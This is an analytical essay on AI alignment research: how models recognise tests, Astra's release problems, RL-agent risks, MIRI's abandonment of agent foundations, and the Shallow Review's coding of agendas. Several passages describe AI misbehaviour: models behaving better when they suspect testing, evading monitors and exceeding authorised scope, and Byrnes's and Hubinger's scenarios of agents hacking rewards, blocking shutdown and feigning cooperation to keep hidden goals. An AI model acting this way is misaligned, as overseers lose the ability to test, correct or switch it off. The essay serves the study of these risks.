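Prosaic research depends on experiments, and an experiment is less informative if the model behaves differently because it has noticed that it is being tested. In 2025, training against covert action made OpenAI's models more likely to notice. In November 2026, according to Exame, OpenAI reported that six of its models wrote that they might be in a test in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

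A model that can recognise tests may misbehave much less often in them than in real use. Suppose, for illustration, that a model never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested and misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in 0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent of them. In real use, where it wrongly suspects a test 10 per cent of the time, it will misbehave in 0.9 × 10 = 9 per cent of cases.

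Actual models have not followed this pattern neatly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a study of models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what a model would do if it behaved better when tested. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. But OpenAI warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

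Findings about models can also go out of date quickly. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models had little control over their written reasoning, and even less after more post-training. It called this good news for monitoring. Eight months later its researchers listed RL among the causes of increased control. The two studies may have varied different things, so they may not contradict each other, but a developer who had planned around the March result would have been too confident about Astra.

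Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. In the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI says that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising them, and was in some cases better at evading monitors. Mowshowitz takes equal scores to mean that developers are losing ground, because a more capable model is harder to test.

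OpenAI's tests found a problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release, which is how iterative alignment is meant to work. It is harder to say what the same tests would have found in a model that behaved well only when it recognised that it was being tested.

### The return of the agent

Neither Christiano nor MIRI expected powerful AI to remain a friendly imitator of human text. Foundational researchers wrote about agents that have their own goals and plan to achieve them, and some researchers now expect large-scale RL to produce such agents.

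David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of RL, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that future agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience. They propose to steer such an agent with a reward that adapts to its user. If the user wants to get fitter, a neural network could turn heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and adjust it based on how satisfied the user reports being.

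Byrnes agrees with the forecast but thinks the plan would fail. An agent that wanted a high score could attach the step counter to a machine that shakes it, or force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the agent off. Developers currently deal with such faults by turning the agent off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to keep producing impressive and profitable systems, until an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' intervention as another obstacle to a high score. It would then have a reason to seem cooperative until they could no longer stop it.

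Even a perfect reward would leave another problem, because RL agents of this kind choose between plans using a learned estimate of the reward, which may be wrong in situations that training never covered. Byrnes compares this to a person who avoids an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would favour the drug, but the person has learned to expect harm from it and may even take medication that blocks its effects. This is sensible for the person, but an agent that did the same would be editing the reward its programmer gave it.

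*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that these failures will return in full once RL is the main source of ability, because developers write reward functions in code rather than natural language. This only partly describes current practice. Developers check programs and mathematics with code, but they also use language models to grade conduct against written rules, and these graders can apply a rule roughly as a person would. If the graders remain reliable as the agents they grade become more capable, Byrnes's argument is much weaker. A commenter on his earlier post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable systems, which would give them tools for alignment.

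Hubinger reaches a similar worry from inside the language-model approach. In early 2024 he had listed three ways in which training could produce catastrophic misalignment:

| Source of the misalignment | Hubinger's probability of catastrophe, early 2024 | His view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10 per cent | 1–5 per cent |
| RL that brings out a bad persona | 10–15 per cent | Seen in practice, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
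| Large amounts of RL on long tasks in the world | 20–25 per cent | Still the most worrying, and hardly encountered yet |

Companies have a strong financial reason to train models on long tasks such as running a business, where gathering resources and influence helps. Enough of this training may create an agent with consistent long-term goals, whereas less would only bring out a persona. To keep those goals, the agent would behave as its developers wished during training. This would earn it full reward, so training would no longer correct the goals. Hubinger's example of an AI chief executive is almost the same as Christiano's 2016 example of a company.

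One commenter disputed Hubinger's claim that there is so far little evidence about the hard cases. The commenter argued that pretraining gives developers a mostly benign starting point, and doubted that RL will ever select strongly enough to move models away from it, since it selects for power-seeking only a little at a time. The commenter also argued that the success of language models shows that intelligence need not take the form of ruthless optimisation. Hubinger partly agrees. He lowered his estimate of the risk from pretraining because models had remained predictors through extensive scaling. They disagree about how much RL it would take to change that, and nobody has published a measurement.

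The record since 2024 supports Christiano's view of how developers would build powerful AI. It is also compatible with MIRI's fear that poorly understood methods would produce agents that nobody knew how to align. Researchers can now observe and study some of the alignment problems in reasoning models, and inoculation prompting and the work of Bakker and Anwar suggest that ordinary experiments can make progress on them. It is harder to know whether the same methods will work on an agent that has a reason to hide such problems.

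To prepare for that case, Hubinger wants researchers to deliberately train small models on long tasks until they develop hidden goals, then use those models to look for training methods that prevent this. Developers would eventually be unable to check the trained model directly, so they would need confidence in the method before starting the real training run. This is close to a worst-case standard, but the confidence would come from experiments on weaker models. It would therefore depend on the belief that findings from weaker models carry over to stronger ones, which is the belief that recent results have made least secure.

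## What became of foundational research after 2023

Large-scale RL is making AI models more like the goal-directed agents that foundational researchers wrote about. But MIRI, which began the best-known research on such agents, no longer has a team working on their theory. It parted ways with its agent foundations researchers at the end of June 2024, a few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

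### MIRI gives up its own programme

MIRI had changed direction several times before, as its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Agent foundations became a main focus in 2013, but from 2017 to 2020 MIRI gave priority to new, engineering-heavy projects. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and supported agent foundations only on a small scale. Agent foundations had therefore lost its central place about seven years before the team left.

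In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project. It made this change partly because the public and policymakers took the risk more seriously than it had expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could build dangerous AGI with few or no new algorithms. This is close to Christiano's 2016 premise, so MIRI moved away from theory partly because some of its staff now found prosaic AGI more likely.

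The reason MIRI stressed most was lack of time. In the autumn of 2023 it polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, raised partly by one answer of 52 years. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI had claimed that theory would help whether powerful systems came in ten years or a hundred. It now judged that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress compared with what was needed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes its leaders as "increasingly pessimistic" that anyone would solve alignment in time.

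In its June newsletter, MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave and work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but no longer expected such research to yield significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funds, but decided against both. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) still supported some alignment research but thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI development.

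The belief hypothesis explains this well. MIRI's leaders changed their forecasts and then dropped the programme the institute was known for. Loyalty to a camp would have led them to protect it. But the new forecasts did not make the decision inevitable. In a dissenting note to the strategy update, one member of MIRI argued that research was still what the institute did best, and that it could use its experience with agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks useful to regulators.

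### Two years without a home

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for over a month and had opened a Patreon account to fund his work. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing roughly the same research. Several former MIRI members also applied for money through a new organization, the Agent Foundations Field Network. According to a comment under MIRI's June newsletter, the network received relatively little money, and people were still applying for grants separately.

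Some of the old MIRI group came back together in 2026. Gillen announces in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat have joined him and Kaarel Hänni at Resolution, a non-profit set up that June. The team intends to continue in that group's spirit, and is working on concepts, trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory.

### What the headcounts can show

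The *Shallow review* gives the only regular estimates of how many people work on each programme. Its editors used only public information and spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. For 2025 they estimate three full-time researchers on the learning-theoretic agenda and one to ten each on tiling agents (the study of agents that preserve their goals when they modify themselves), natural abstractions and ARC's heuristic explanations. That is 6 to 33 people in total on the four theoretical programmes, compared with an estimate of more than 500 on post-training.

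The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* names eight people under agent foundations but gives no headcount. It also lists Demski under tiling agents and Eisenstat under natural abstractions, so adding the entries together counts some people twice.

Comparing the 2025 figures with those in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* is harder, because the editors redrew many of the entries:

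| Work | 2024 | 2025 | Why the figure changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 1,000+ | Over 500 | Probably a new guess, since the editors qualify the later figure with "in some sense" |
| Sparse coding, which splits a network's activity into interpretable features | 10–50 | 50–100 | Possibly real growth, since both editions describe the work in the same words |
| How structure develops during training | "10+?" | 10–50 | The first figure is for one organisation, Timaeus, and the second for the whole topic |
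| How networks represent what they predict | 1–10 | 10–50 | The first figure is for one organisation, Simplex, and the second also covers academic groups |

The apparent halving of post-training is therefore not evidence that companies cut back, and much of the growth in the last two rows comes from entries that cover more. The 2024 editors also replaced the term "prosaic alignment" with "iterative alignment", a change only of name, because they held that a name should be acceptable to the people it covers.

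MIRI announced the closure of its team, but the closure would be hard to detect in these numbers. A handful of people can leave an entry estimated at one to ten without changing the estimate, and Demski and Eisenstat kept working on the same subjects after losing MIRI as their employer. The 2024 editors write that "MIRI is a policy org now". They add that the turn from alignment towards control, which they had noted in the 2023 edition, seemed to have continued.

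### Trust, ignorance and concepts

Demski calls his programme tiling agents, comparing an agent that builds successors like itself to a tile repeated across a floor. Its broad question is when one intelligence can trust another. This matters because an AI system that trusts its own later judgement has less reason to rewrite itself in harmful ways, and because people need to know when their trust in an AI is justified. His most developed results so far are the 2025 theorems about agents that maximise expected utility, which work best for an agent that settles its whole plan at the start.

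In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy seeks a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI, and a definition of what it means for two agents to be aligned. A standard Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses, and most guarantees about its learning assume that one of those hypotheses is true. A real agent is a small part of the world it reasons about, so it can't hold a complete description of that world. In Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave others open. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges an action by its expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set.

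Suppose a delivery robot knows only that a bridge has a probability between 0.5 and 0.9 of being open. Taking the bridge is worth 10 if it is open and nothing if it is shut, while a detour is always worth 6. A Bayesian robot that settles on a probability of 0.7 values the bridge at 7 and takes it. An infra-Bayesian robot uses the lowest probability, values the bridge at 0.5 × 10 = 5, and takes the detour. Here the agent itself reasons from the worst case, whereas ARC used the worst case to judge training methods.

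In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Alexander Appel and Kosoy let an adversary pick any distribution in the set at every step. They prove limits on regret, which is how much worse a learner does over time than if it had chosen well from the start. They leave open how much computation such a learner would need, a question that a theory of practical agents would have to answer. The programme has continued, and LessWrong's *Agent foundations* page lists an April 2026 paper by Kosoy on sequence prediction.

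Eisenstat's theory of condensation is about how a mind should divide what it knows into concepts. For example, someone might keep notes on two observations, each consisting of two random bits. The observations share one bit, so there are three different bits in all.

- With a single note that holds all three bits, anyone who wants only the first observation must read one irrelevant bit.
- With one note for each observation, the common bit appears twice, and a reader who wants both observations reads four bits to learn three.
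- With one note for the common bit and one for each of the others, the reader needs two bits for either observation and three for both.

The third arrangement wastes nothing. When notes on two observations waste nothing, the shared note must be a natural latent in Wentworth's sense, because either observation is enough to work it out and the observations are independent once it is known. Two minds that keep perfectly efficient notes will therefore have equivalent shared notes. Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* extends the idea to larger collections of observations, where any subset can have its own note. Most real data can't be divided without some waste, so the theory's usefulness depends on how well it handles imperfect arrangements. Gillen's team plans to use the theory as the basis for its work on concepts.

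Alex Altair's group, Dovetail, works on foundations more generally and has run a fellowship to train newcomers. It wants to help humanity navigate the creation of powerful AI through mathematics that explains the nature of AI agents, according to *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science*. Its most notable recent result may be negative. Alfred Harwood, who has worked with the group, and Gillen found the error in Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics.

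### Theory about trained networks

While agent foundations was losing its institutional home, other theorists were studying trained networks. Their work included debate theory, singular learning theory and ARC's research on estimating rare failures. Simplex, a small research organisation, comes closest to the foundational programmes because it starts by asking what any system must keep track of to predict the future.

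Its researchers take the answer from computational mechanics, a branch of physics. Suppose a hidden process with three possible states produces a stream of symbols. The best predictor can't see the state, so it keeps a probability for each one and updates all three after every symbol. The probabilities add up to 1, so they correspond to a point in a triangle, and the points that all possible histories lead to can form a fractal. In 2024 Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues trained a small transformer only to predict the next symbol in such a stream, and found nearly the same fractal in its internal activity. The theory had described this structure before anyone looked for it, so an experiment could have shown the theory to be wrong. Nobody has yet tested Kosoy's or Eisenstat's theories in this way.

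Much of the new money has gone to theory of this kind. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, which offers grants of up to £1 million, and sometimes more, to researchers in fields that include learning theory and information theory. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the total fund at over £27 million, of which OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million. OpenAI argues that some outside researchers should do foundational work unlike that of the companies, in case current methods stop scaling as expected. In Britain, ARIA also funds mathematics through Safeguarded AI, and the 2025 review lists both ARIA and UK AISI among the funders of Kosoy's agenda.

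The largest sum was a $160 million grant to Resolution from a private donor, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it the organisation's biggest grant for technical AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and on the need for computing power. The two sides agreed the grant in six weeks. In 2024 the people who had left MIRI's team could hardly raise money for their own salaries.

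Resolution brings together UK AISI's Alignment Team and Timaeus, and aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, leads its research. Most of the subjects it lists, such as debate, learning theory and ARC's kind of explanation, concern trained models. Agent foundations appears as one part of game theory. Resolution hopes that some of its deeper ideas will be useful on top of existing language models. So the revival of theory rests largely on the prosaic assumption, even though it now includes part of MIRI's old team.

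### Did the field give up too early?

MIRI's 2024 decision to stop sponsoring research on problems it thought humanity had to solve drew sharp criticism from people who shared its fears about AI. MIRI wanted governments to halt AI development, and one commenter under its June newsletter pointed out that a pause is useful only if somebody does something with the extra time.

A reply from MIRI's side explained that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, although the person replying thought the world was better off with the work than without it. According to Malo Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky also believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather use a pause to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. The commenter had anticipated this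 and argued that those people would want as much earlier work as possible.

Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that AI systems might soon speed up research and that this kind of theory should be ready when they did. After talking to the team, the commenter decided that the researchers would do better in their own institution, where they could set the agenda and would not depend on an employer that had lost hope in them.

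MIRI's record is weaker evidence against foundational research than it seems, because of MIRI's secrecy. Demski writes that he felt burned out by highly secretive work. He thinks that getting less feedback slowed the research significantly, although some people at MIRI disagreed. MIRI published little for years, so outsiders had few chances to correct or extend its work. Even so, its published work on trust between agents ran into technical obstacles that openness might not have removed.

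The opposing view is that researchers moved to trained networks because they could find out there whether they were wrong. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Altair, the founder of Dovetail, accepts that his field does not get the usual feedback. On the classical account, a scientific theory has to match observations and predict new ones. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, which need not describe anything real. Agent foundations has to describe real agents, so proving a theorem is not enough, but Altair finds it hard to imagine an experiment that would help him. He compares being asked for one to being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype.

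One reader of the essay answered that experiments are how researchers learn whether a mathematical framework corresponds to anything in the world. Another compared the field to string theory, where physicists study energies that no experiment can reach. Altair replied that he wants a theory of agency that makes testable predictions about present and near-future systems, and the critic asked to see those predictions. A defender of the field offered Alan Turing as a precedent. Turing studied something real, the nature of computation, and his 1936 paper did not depend on experiments.

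Turing's work is an example of how research of this kind can succeed, but it isn't proof that agent foundations will. Other mathematicians soon reached equivalent definitions of computation by different routes, which gave people a reason to trust Turing's before there were computers to test it on. Agent foundations has no definition of agency with that kind of support. In a 2024 conversation, *Empirical vs. Mathematical Joints of Nature* (Alex and Elizabeth), Altair was unsure what it would mean for such a field to settle on a paradigm. In May 2026 a LessWrong user was still asking for papers that formalise agency in general. If Eisenstat's and Wentworth's separate accounts of concepts agreed, that would be a small piece of the kind of support Turing's definition had, and they do agree in the simple case of two observations.

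### Theorems from machines

Resolution's case for theory depends on a change since 2024. It cites a 2026 result in which AI systems played a central part, the disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, each one unit from the next, give n − 1 such pairs. Other arrangements give more, but Erdős conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than n.

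According to Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, Irving thinks companies have neglected theory because tinkering has worked so well for them, and that theory may be unusually easy to automate. Models can suggest conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. A proof checker rejects a faulty proof however persuasive it looks, but a model running badly designed experiments can produce thousands of results before anyone notices the mistake. Irving also values negative results. A proof that an alignment method must fail could give a company grounds to drop it, or a government grounds to slow development.

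This helps programmes whose questions are already precise. Researchers can give an AI system ARC's conjecture about reversible circuits and the theorems on debate almost as they stand. Agent foundations benefits less, because much of the difficulty is in working out what to prove. The 2013 method for getting round Löb's theorem, for example, was valid mathematics with no clear meaning for a real agent, and faster proofs would not have fixed that. Resolution itself suggests that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that AI models do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. It also expects its theorems to concern simplified models, so even formally checked proofs will need experimental support.

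Still, infra-Bayesianism and condensation have definitions, and AI systems could work out the consequences of those definitions much faster than the few people who now study them. AI systems could also search for mistakes like the one that Gillen and Harwood found. If a definition turned out to have absurd consequences, researchers could abandon it within days, which would supply some of the feedback that Altair's critics say is missing. But a definition with sensible consequences might still not describe real agents.

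MIRI gave up on theory because AI was advancing too fast. Resolution has taken it up partly because AI is now so advanced, but the same progress leaves less time, and Resolution is not confident that automated research will arrive early enough to help. Gillen is more doubtful. He expects his team's work, like most AI safety work, to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally gives higher priority to efforts to delay it. He does not know how much AI will speed up the research, and before joining he worried that Resolution's work on automation might make AI more capable. His forecast is close to the one that led MIRI to close its team, yet he and three of his colleagues are doing much the same research as before. His reasons include curiosity and the value of continuing to add to what people know about alignment.

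## The 2025 Shallow Review: both questions asked of every agenda

ARC, Redwood and Gillen's team could each be unusual, so a broader test is to apply the labels to every programme in the field. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* tried to do this in December 2025. It covers 74 research programmes, which it calls agendas, and for most of them it records what kind of work it is and how bad a situation the researchers hope to handle. Both questions come from a table that Richard Ngo published in 2024.

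### Ngo's table

Ngo wanted to separate alignment research from capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more. People often try to do this by looking at a project's effects, but *Defining alignment research* gives three reasons why that fails. First, useful discoveries tend to have effects beyond their original purpose. Training on human feedback (RLHF), for example, makes a language model more obedient but also better at carrying out a task from start to finish. Second, researchers disagree about which effects are good, depending on how dangerous they think AI is. Third, most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities work, because it improves performance on narrow tasks and is unlikely to carry over to others.

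Ngo proposes judging research instead by whether it focuses on worst-case misbehaviour and whether it takes a scientific approach. Scientists mainly want to understand how a thing works, while engineers mainly want to make it work. Among scientists, he favours those who study a model's cognition over those who study only its behaviour.

Ngo borrows this distinction from the history of psychology. In the mid-20th century, behaviourists thought scientists could not study mental states and should only describe patterns of behaviour. B. F. Skinner tried to explain language as responses to stimuli. Noam Chomsky replied that this could not explain how people handle an enormous range of sentences they have never encountered. Ngo thinks machine learning today resembles psychology in the 1950s. Most researchers study how training data shape behaviour, which works for narrow tasks. But a model that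 behaves consistently across many tasks is hard to predict without knowing what goes on inside it, and its behaviour alone does not reveal its motives.

The two traits give a table with nine boxes:

| | Average-case | Pessimistic-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
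| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scalable oversight means helping people supervise systems whose work they can't easily check, for example through debate. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithms inside a trained network, and concept-based interpretability looks for the parts of the network's internal activity that represent particular ideas.

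Ngo defines capabilities research as work near the top left corner and alignment research as work near the bottom right, with a spectrum between them. By this definition, agent foundations is the most typical alignment research. RLHF, which far more people work on, is one box away from scaling.

Ngo calls the exact placements "inherently subjective". For example, he puts adversarial robustness in the engineering row because the best defences are still fairly crude, even though researchers have done plenty of rigorous science on inputs that fool a model. He chose its row by what the field has achieved and its column by what it is trying to prevent.

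### A reviewer's objections

The reader who wanted to replace "worst-case" with "robust" also wanted to replace "cognitivist" with "gears-level". A gears-level account explains the mechanism that produces a result, while a surface-level one only records the result. The reader argues that research on a model's internals can still be superficial. For example, a researcher might find that changing one parameter of an algorithm improves its performance, without learning why. Ngo could answer that this is not a study of cognition, since it does not mention beliefs or goals. The reader expects and accepts this answer, but still thinks the line between mechanism and surface is easier to draw.

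The reviewer also proposes asking whether a claim is precise or vague. Scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance improves as its size, data and computing power increase, are precise but do not explain the improvement. Some of Christiano's work, by contrast, aims to be robust but is not yet very precise.

Another proposed question is whether research deals with people as well as AI. The reviewer calls alignment a two-body problem, in which an AI has to fit the wishes of people who are confused about what they want. The reviewer therefore hopes for a theory of agents that covers both, which is also the aim of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Ngo's table doesn't make this distinction. Its bottom row covers the cognitive science of AI models, so it would leave out a psychologist's study of how people form preferences.

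The reviewer's last, minor complaint is that Ngo puts too much weight on understanding deep learning, when a better route to AI might start from a different design. This is a version of the dispute between prosaic and foundational researchers. Ngo's two axes do not capture it, because his bottom row contains both mechanistic interpretability, which is about trained networks, and agent foundations, which is about any agent.

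### How the reviewers changed the question

The reviewers adapted the table's rows into a code they call "general approach" and its columns into one they call "target case". On the review website's *Methodology* page, they describe both codes as their "best guess".

The approach code has four values. Engineering means repeatedly adjusting a system's outputs, behavioural work studies how outputs depend on inputs, and cognitive work studies the algorithms that turn inputs into outputs. The reviewers added the fourth, maths or philosophy, for work that supplies concepts to the other three.

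For the target case, an early forum copy of the review by Arb Research, the group that produced it, asks which part of the range of possible alignment difficulty an agenda aims to help with. It describes the possibilities as follows:

- In the *optimistic case*, which the entries call "average", a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning, pretraining gives it roughly human values, and it cannot deceive people without practice. Dangerous abilities are also harder to develop than alignment.
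- In the *worst case*, models commonly seek power, deceive people at the first attempt, hide messages in ordinary text, and interfere with their own training.
- The *pessimistic case* lies between the two.

Ngo's columns separate research on a model's typical performance from research on its rare failures. The review's target case instead separates agendas by whether they would help in a world where alignment turns out to be easy or one where it turns out to be hard. The two distinctions differ in roughly the way that the worst case over inputs differs from the worst case over assumptions.

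The classifiers that Anthropic trained to block jailbreaks can reasonably be classed as either worst-case or average-case work. Their developers paid people to search for the worst possible prompt, which is close to the adversarial robustness work that Ngo puts in his worst-case column. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) includes the classifiers and codes its agenda as "engineering" and "average case". The classifiers have to withstand the most skilful users, but they would do much less against a model trying to get round them by hiding information in innocent-looking text.

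### Counting the codes

The data give a target case for 62 of the 74 agendas: 25 average, 19 pessimistic and 18 worst. Of the other 12, the early forum copy describes four as "mixed" and one as "varies". The remaining seven have no target case. For example, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists the approach as "cognitive" but gives no target case.

| Approach | Average | Pessimistic | Worst | Mixed or varies | No target case | Total |
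|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Behavioural | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Cognitive | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Maths or philosophy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Two approaches, or "varies" | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| No approach given | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total** | 25 | 19 | 18 | 5 | 7 | 74 |

The target cases come from the website, and most of the approaches come from the early forum copy, so some of the eight agendas listed here without an approach may have one elsewhere in the data.

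The published forum version leaves out many of the codes, and not at random. Only five of its first 20 agendas have a target case, four pessimistic and one worst-case. The website gives a target case for all 20, and 14 are average-case. Someone who counted from the forum version would conclude that hardly anyone works on the average case.

The two axes are closely related in practice, even though Ngo's table has one example in every box. Of the 47 agendas with a target case and a single approach that is engineering, behavioural or cognitive, 16 are engineering agendas. If approach and target case were unrelated, about 7.5 of those 16 would be average-case and about four would be worst-case. Instead, 14 are average-case and none are worst-case. Of the 18 cognitive agendas, 16 are pessimistic or worst-case.

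This pattern is weaker than it first appears, for two reasons. Six of the 14 average-case engineering agendas belong to one family, iterative alignment, whose members share one list of assumptions. Without them, the engineering figure falls from 14 out of 16 to 8 out of 10. The table also leaves out agendas that combine approaches. If each of those is counted once under every approach it uses, the gap is smaller but still large, with 16 of the 24 agendas that have an engineering component being average-case, compared with 4 of the 25 that have a cognitive component.

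One explanation is that researchers who expect trouble want to look inside the model because they don't trust its behaviour. Another is that the reviewers, who chose both codes, expected this pattern and coded accordingly. The data can't separate these explanations. That would require asking the researchers themselves, or having one group code the approaches and another code the target cases without seeing the first group's codes.

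Counting agendas also gives the same weight to a programme with over 500 people as to one with fewer than ten. The average-case agendas list about 330 outputs, mostly papers and blog posts, compared with about 165 for the pessimistic agendas and 175 for the worst-case ones, though some outputs appear under more than one agenda. The average case accounts for nearly half of these outputs, compared with 40 per cent of the coded agendas. The review's editors admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. That probably leaves out more of the early theoretical work than of the engineering.

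Some of the codes are hard to reconcile. The reviewers describe scheming as a sophisticated, strategic form of deception, yet they code tests for deception as "worst case" and tests for scheming as "pessimistic", which is milder. Both entries have the same approach code. The reviewers divided some 70 entries among a team and had about two hours for each, so a few inconsistencies like this are to be expected, and they make any single placement unreliable.

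### Where Ngo and the reviewers differ

The reviewers say they used Ngo's categories, so readers can check their placements against his. Seven of his nine examples have a reasonable counterpart in the review. The other two, scaling and optimisation science, do not, because the review covers only safety research.

| Ngo's example | Ngo's column | Counterpart in the review | Review's target case | Same? |
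|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Pessimistic | Iterative alignment after pretraining | Average | No |
| Adversarial robustness | Worst | Safeguards | Average | No |
| Scalable oversight | Pessimistic | Debate | Worst | No |
| AI control | Worst | Control | Worst | Yes |
| Concept-based interpretability | Average | Activation engineering | Average | Yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Pessimistic | Reverse engineering | Worst | No |
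| Agent foundations | Worst | Agent foundations | Worst | Yes |

The reviewers and Ngo agree on three of the seven items. If they had each placed every item at random in one of three columns, they would have agreed on at least three about 43 per cent of the time. So the comparison provides no evidence that they share a standard, but seven items are too few to show that they do not.

The choice of counterparts matters as much as the small number. The reviewers assign the average case to activation engineering, which steers a model by changing its internal activity. But they assign the pessimistic case to finding the directions in a network that correspond to high-level concepts, an agenda at least as close to Ngo's "concept-based interpretability". For scalable oversight, the nearest match could be debate (worst), supervising AI systems that improve other AI systems (pessimistic), or using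 weak models to supervise stronger ones (average). For mechanistic interpretability, it could be reverse engineering (worst), comparing a model before and after fine-tuning (pessimistic), or sparse coding (average). Depending on these choices, the number of agreements ranges from two to five.

In two of the four disagreements, over RLHF and adversarial robustness in the engineering row, the reviewers chose a less demanding case than Ngo. They chose a more demanding one for debate and reverse engineering, which both have a cognitive component in the review. The changed question could explain this pattern. A method that improves outputs is useful mainly if outputs can be trusted, however hard its developers search for bad prompts, while a method that recovers the algorithm inside a network might still work on a model that deceives people. The range of research covered may also play a part.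 Ngo's average-case column includes scaling, which makes RLHF look fairly cautious, but RLHF is one of the least demanding methods within safety research.

The three agreements may be less solid than they look. The reviewers' definition and Ngo's both put AI control and agent foundations at the demanding end, but the two areas are there for different reasons. Control researchers plan for early powerful AI systems that are misaligned and trying to get around safety measures. Agent foundations researchers are mostly thinking about a future superintelligence and want theorems with no exceptions.

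### Aims, achievements and beliefs

The target case describes what an agenda *aims* to help with. It does not measure how well any method works, so a worst-case code is not evidence of reliability. ARC's heuristic explanations have this code, although ARC's strongest published theorem concerns an average over random weights and ARC cannot yet fully explain very small trained networks. Reverse engineering has the same code because its supporters hope for high-confidence checks on a model's goals, which nobody can yet carry out on a large model.

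The code records researchers' aims only second-hand. The reviewers asked ten friends to read the draft and then asked 50 researchers to check the parts about their own fields, so mistakes had some chance of being caught. But the reviewers did not always act on earlier corrections. After the 2024 edition, Altair objected that his work was pessimistic-case, not worst-case. The 2025 edition lists him under agent foundations and codes the whole agenda as worst-case. That may be right for most of the people listed, but a single code cannot show differences among them.

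*Methodology* goes further and treats the target case as a sign of "implied optimism". This inference is doubtful, because ARC's programme is coded worst-case, but Christiano, who founded ARC and returned in 2026 to direct it, is fairly hopeful about existing methods and regards ARC's work as a backup in case they fail. An average-case agenda does not prove optimism either, since a pessimist on a post-training team may be doing what the employer needs.

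The names listed under the agendas are also evidence against reading the code as a person's belief. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind appears under post-training (average), tests for scheming (pessimistic) and debate (worst). Jacob Steinhardt appears under post-training, extracting hidden knowledge from models (worst) and AI tools for explaining other AI systems (pessimistic). Mary Phuong appears under capability tests (average), tests for scheming, and tests of whether models know they are being tested (worst). Nobody can consistently believe that alignment is easy, middling and very hard at once, so these researchers probably work on several problems that call for different standards, or want protection against several possible worlds.

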